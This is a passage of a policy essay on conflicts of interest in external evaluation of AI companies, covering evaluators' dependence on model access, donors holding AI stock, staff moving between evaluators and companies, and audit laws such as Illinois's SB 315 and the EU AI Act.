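| METR | METR and the company, by agreement | Donors, with free model use from companies | The company | No |
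| Apollo Research | The company, if Apollo accepts | Usually the company | The company | No |
| AISI | AISI and the company, by agreement | Taxpayers | The company | No |

AI companies can cut off all three evaluators' access to their models, and this may matter more than who pays the evaluators. The ControlAI adviser reports that insiders at evaluation organisations said they couldn't publicly oppose AI companies without losing that access. This account is anonymous and second-hand, but METR's leader said something similar on the record, in an interview that the essay quotes. She wouldn't describe METR's work up to then as "actually providing meaningful oversight", partly because confidentiality agreements gave METR no formal right to alert anyone to a danger.

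*Clarifying METR's auditing role* describes a period when METR had run only informal pilots and had no firm commitments on access. Its arrangements had improved by 2026, when it published a joint assessment of the risks from AI agents used inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) says the need for good relationships with the companies influenced how METR designed that project. For instance, METR offered them a "silent exit option", which presumably meant a company could drop out without METR announcing it.

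A silent exit can mislead readers in the same way as an unpublished drug trial. Suppose six companies join and the two with the worst results leave. Readers see four reasonably good results and don't know that six joined. There is no sign that this happened in METR's pilot, and some companies might not have joined without the option to leave silently. But readers can't rule out a silent exit, which is a drawback of depending on the companies' goodwill.

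METR sent the companies a draft a week before publication to notify them, not to ask for their approval. It also judged which of the companies' redactions mattered to its conclusions, a judgement it calls subjective.

METR depends on the companies but has still criticised them. It called the evidence in part of Anthropic's February risk report inadequate, and Anthropic still gave METR eleven weeks of access from August. This is good evidence that a company will tolerate some criticism. The test would have been harder if METR's report had delayed a model just before a share sale.

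### Embedded evaluators

In September 2026, Anthropic promised to let outside evaluators work inside the company, and OpenAI said it would do the same. According to Mowshowitz, Anthropic presents this in its prospectus as a step it will take whether or not other companies do, but it will slow AI development only if the rest of the industry does too.

An embedded evaluator could see much more than someone who gets a finished model for ten days. She could find out which tests the company ran but didn't report, ask why an engineer restarted a run, and notice a problem months before release. That would remove much of the secrecy that makes in-house assessments hard to check.

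An external evaluator might still be unable to tell anyone what she found. METR's staff had deep access at Anthropic this autumn, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. A company that pledges to let evaluators in should therefore also specify what they may publish, who settles disputes about redactions, and whom they can warn in an emergency. Since the pledge is voluntary, a company that doesn't like its embedded evaluators can presumably ask them to leave.

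Months of working in the same office could also make an evaluator reluctant to disappoint the people around her. Rotating evaluators would reduce this problem, but each new one would have to learn the company's systems. Duflo and colleagues suggest assigning auditors for longer than a year when getting to know a client takes a lot of work. Learning an AI company's testing software probably does, so two years might be more sensible than one.

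### What the law requires

Illinois's SB 315 will require audits of AI companies from 2028, so a company won't be able to avoid an audit just by refusing access. But Gujarat's audits were compulsory too, and they were largely worthless under the usual system. If companies choose and pay their auditors and nobody re-checks the work, auditors in Illinois will have much the same reasons to be lenient as those in Gujarat did.

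California's AB 1405, as introduced in 2025, would require AI auditors to enrol with a state agency. A register could help customers avoid the worst auditors, but it wouldn't be enough alone. Gujarat's auditors still filed false reports, even though they needed a certificate and could lose it for doing so.

The accord that six technology companies signed at the White House on 29 September 2026 also calls for an external auditor. It is voluntary, and nobody can enforce it in court. A company that finds the auditor too strict could ignore the findings or leave the accord, though either would do some harm to its reputation.

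The European Union's AI Act is the nearest thing to Gujarat's new system. The European Commission can evaluate a general-purpose model itself or appoint independent experts to do it, and it can demand access that the company can't lawfully end. If it finds a serious risk, it can require the company to restrict the model or withdraw it from the European market. But the company doesn't need the Commission's approval before release, so this isn't external sign-off. Withdrawing a model may also come too late if people have already misused it.

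### Donors who own AI stock

An evaluator that takes no money from AI companies may still take money from people who own shares in those companies. The amounts and ties are easier to trace for some evaluators than for others.

METR names many of its supporters but doesn't disclose how much each gave. They include Schmidt Sciences, which former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt co-founded, and individuals at Jane Street, a trading firm that has invested in Anthropic. METR also receives grants recommended by the Survival and Flourishing Fund, which Skype co-founder Jaan Tallinn backs. Tallinn led Anthropic's first large funding round in 2021, and Schmidt took part in it. Tallinn and Schmidt may have sold or given away some of their shares since.

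Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook, invested in the same round. He is the main donor behind Coefficient Giving (formerly Open Philanthropy), which directs a large share of the money for AI safety research. He has reportedly moved his Anthropic stake into a non-profit vehicle, so he wouldn't profit personally, but the stake's value would still affect how much there is to give away.

Epoch AI's *Our funding* shows how large these grants can be. Epoch, a non-profit that tracks AI progress and tests models, lists five grants from Coefficient Giving between March 2025 and October 2026, totaling $34.6 million. The latest was for $22.7 million. Epoch deserves credit for publishing the amounts, since most evaluators don't.

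Coefficient Giving's *Conflict of Interest Policy* requires staff who investigate grants to list their financial interests and close relationships, and to update the list at least once a year. The legal team may then bring in an independent reviewer or take the person off the grant. Staff also can't trade shares on a restricted list. But the published summary covers staff and doesn't mention the donors' investments, and rules for grant investigators do little about a donor's own conflict of interest.

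*Who Funds the Watchdogs*, an essay published in 2026, argues that the tie goes further. Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of Coefficient Giving, is married to Anthropic's president, Daniela Amodei, and joined Anthropic in January 2025. The essay found no evidence that he had influenced grants while at Anthropic. Its figures need care, though, because it gives $336 million both as Coefficient Giving's spending on AI safety since 2017 and as its spending on all causes since 2011, and that is far too low for all causes.

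According to the same essay, the non-profit Redwood Research reported revenue of $10 million in 2023 and $22,060 in 2024. American non-profits generally record a grant for several years as revenue in the year the donor promises it, so the fall may show that Redwood's donors gave in large lumps, not that they abandoned it. Either way, an evaluator with so few donors would struggle if one of them took offence.

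### How much do the indirect ties matter?

Suppose a donor owns $100 million of Anthropic stock and gives an evaluator $2 million a year, a tenth of the evaluator's budget. If a harsh report lowers the share price by 5%, the donor loses $5 million. Withdrawing his grant wouldn't recover the money, so he would do so only out of anger or in the hope of softer reports later. The researcher who wrote the report loses nothing unless the evaluator cuts her job. An in-house assessor with 50,000 shares would lose $207,500 at once from the same drop, so the outside researcher's indirect tie to the share price seems much weaker.

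The best public test case is probably SaferAI, which rates AI companies' safety practices. According to *Who Funds the Watchdogs*, Tallinn is its main funder, an Anthropic researcher sits on its advisory board, and Anthropic consistently comes first in its ratings. But SaferAI has lowered Anthropic's score from 2.2 to about 1.7 out of 5. The ranking could be fair, since some company has to come first, and we would not expect an organisation doing its funder a favour to lower Anthropic's score.

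Donors may have more influence when they decide which evaluators to fund. A donor who thinks that careful companies should build powerful AI will naturally prefer evaluators who help them do it carefully over people who want them to stop. The money can therefore affect which questions evaluators ask, even if nobody changes a finding. But a donor with the same opinions and no stock would probably make the same grants.

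METR has responded with stricter rules on donations. Its founder, Elizabeth Barnes, wrote in *ElizabethBarnes's Quick takes* that METR was "definitely not immune from conflicting incentives". At the time, METR was open to donations from AI companies' employees, as long as they weren't senior decision-makers and gave less than half of its funding. It now refuses all such donations, including gifts that an employee directs someone else to make, according to METR's *Why donate?*. This could cost METR a lot of money, because Anthropic's employees have pledged billions of dollars of stock to charity and many of them want to fund AI safety.

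The rule may not keep out all employees' money. METR accepts money from pooled funds, where a manager decides how to spend many people's combined donations. If an Anthropic employee gives to such a fund without asking it to support METR, METR could still receive her money. But METR wouldn't know which donor to please, so this is a much smaller worry than a direct donation.

Barnes, who used to work at OpenAI, also sold all her OpenAI stock to limit conflicts with METR's work. She had signed the agreement with the non-disparagement clause when she left, although she later got legal advice that it was unlikely to be enforceable. Selling her stock removed one interest outsiders could worry about, but it didn't release her from her promise not to criticise the company.

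Outsiders can't check all of METR's relationships. *How we protect confidential information* (METR, 2026) describes six levels of secrecy, which cover METR's funding and its relationships with AI companies as well as the companies' technical information. METR has good reason to keep secrets, since companies wouldn't give access to an evaluator that leaked their information. But it could publish the size of each large donation without revealing anything about a model.

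### Who is qualified to judge?

People also move between evaluation organizations and AI companies. The ControlAI adviser points out that leading figures at METR and AISI used to work at OpenAI or Google DeepMind, and that Apollo's staff have moved in both directions. An evaluator who hopes to work at Anthropic next year has some reason to stay on good terms with it, even if she owns no stock.

Barnes replies that good evaluators need to understand the newest safety research, so METR has to hire people who might otherwise work at AI companies. One reader of the ControlAI adviser's essay made a similar point about finance, where regulators and banks often hire from each other because few people understand the subject. The reader thought critics should look at what evaluators do rather than whom they know, and considered the fear of losing access a much better objection.

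That seems right about expertise, but it doesn't resolve the problem of future jobs. An evaluator could agree not to work for a company for a year after assessing its model, and her employer could pay her for the wait. She would also have to sell any stock she kept from a former employer, or not assess that company's models.

Money is part of the difficulty. Barnes wrote that METR's hiring depended partly on fundraising because AI companies' pay was rising so fast. A central fund like Gujarat's could help. Paying 40 evaluators $900,000 each, the top of the 2024 estimate for mid-level staff at AI companies, would cost $36 million a year. If four companies split the cost, each would pay $9 million, which is a little over an hour of Anthropic's third-quarter revenue. A public body could collect the money and assign the evaluators, so that no company paid its own evaluators.

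Random assignment would be harder to arrange for AI. Gujarat had 42 audit firms in the first year of the experiment, but only a few organisations can test the most advanced AI models. If there were three evaluators, a company would soon know them all and could hire away the best.

### The power to say no

The ControlAI adviser's deeper objection to outside evaluation is that a company can go ahead unless an evaluator shows that its model is dangerous. The adviser thinks the company should have to show that the model is safe. This is a good criticism of voluntary testing but a weaker one of external sign-off, because sign-off would make the company wait for approval.

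Another reader compared AI with medicines. Since 1962, American law has required drug companies to show that a drug is safe and works before they can sell it, but that requirement built on decades of weaker laws. On this view, today's evaluators are developing the tests that a future regulator will need. That hope is reasonable, but a government could also treat friendly evaluators as a reason not to pass a law.

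An official with the power to block models would have biases too. If she approves a model that causes a disaster, people will blame her. If she blocks a safe model that would have helped doctors find a new treatment, few people will know. This gives her a reason to be too strict, whereas company assessors have a reason to be too lenient. A government might also press her to approve a model quickly because it wants the tax revenue or fears that a rival country will get ahead. Publishing her reasons, and letting the company appeal to people who haven't worked for it, would help with both problems.

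Sign-off before release would also miss dangers that arise earlier, when a company's own staff use the model. METR's joint report with the four companies dealt with this kind of use. An approval rule would have to apply before internal use as well, which would mean more decisions and less time for each.

Even with external sign-off, most of the evidence would come from the company. An outside body with 40 evaluators can't repeat everything that hundreds of staff have done, so it would rely on in-house assessors to say which tests they ran and what went wrong. It would therefore still be worth paying those assessors in cash rather than equity.
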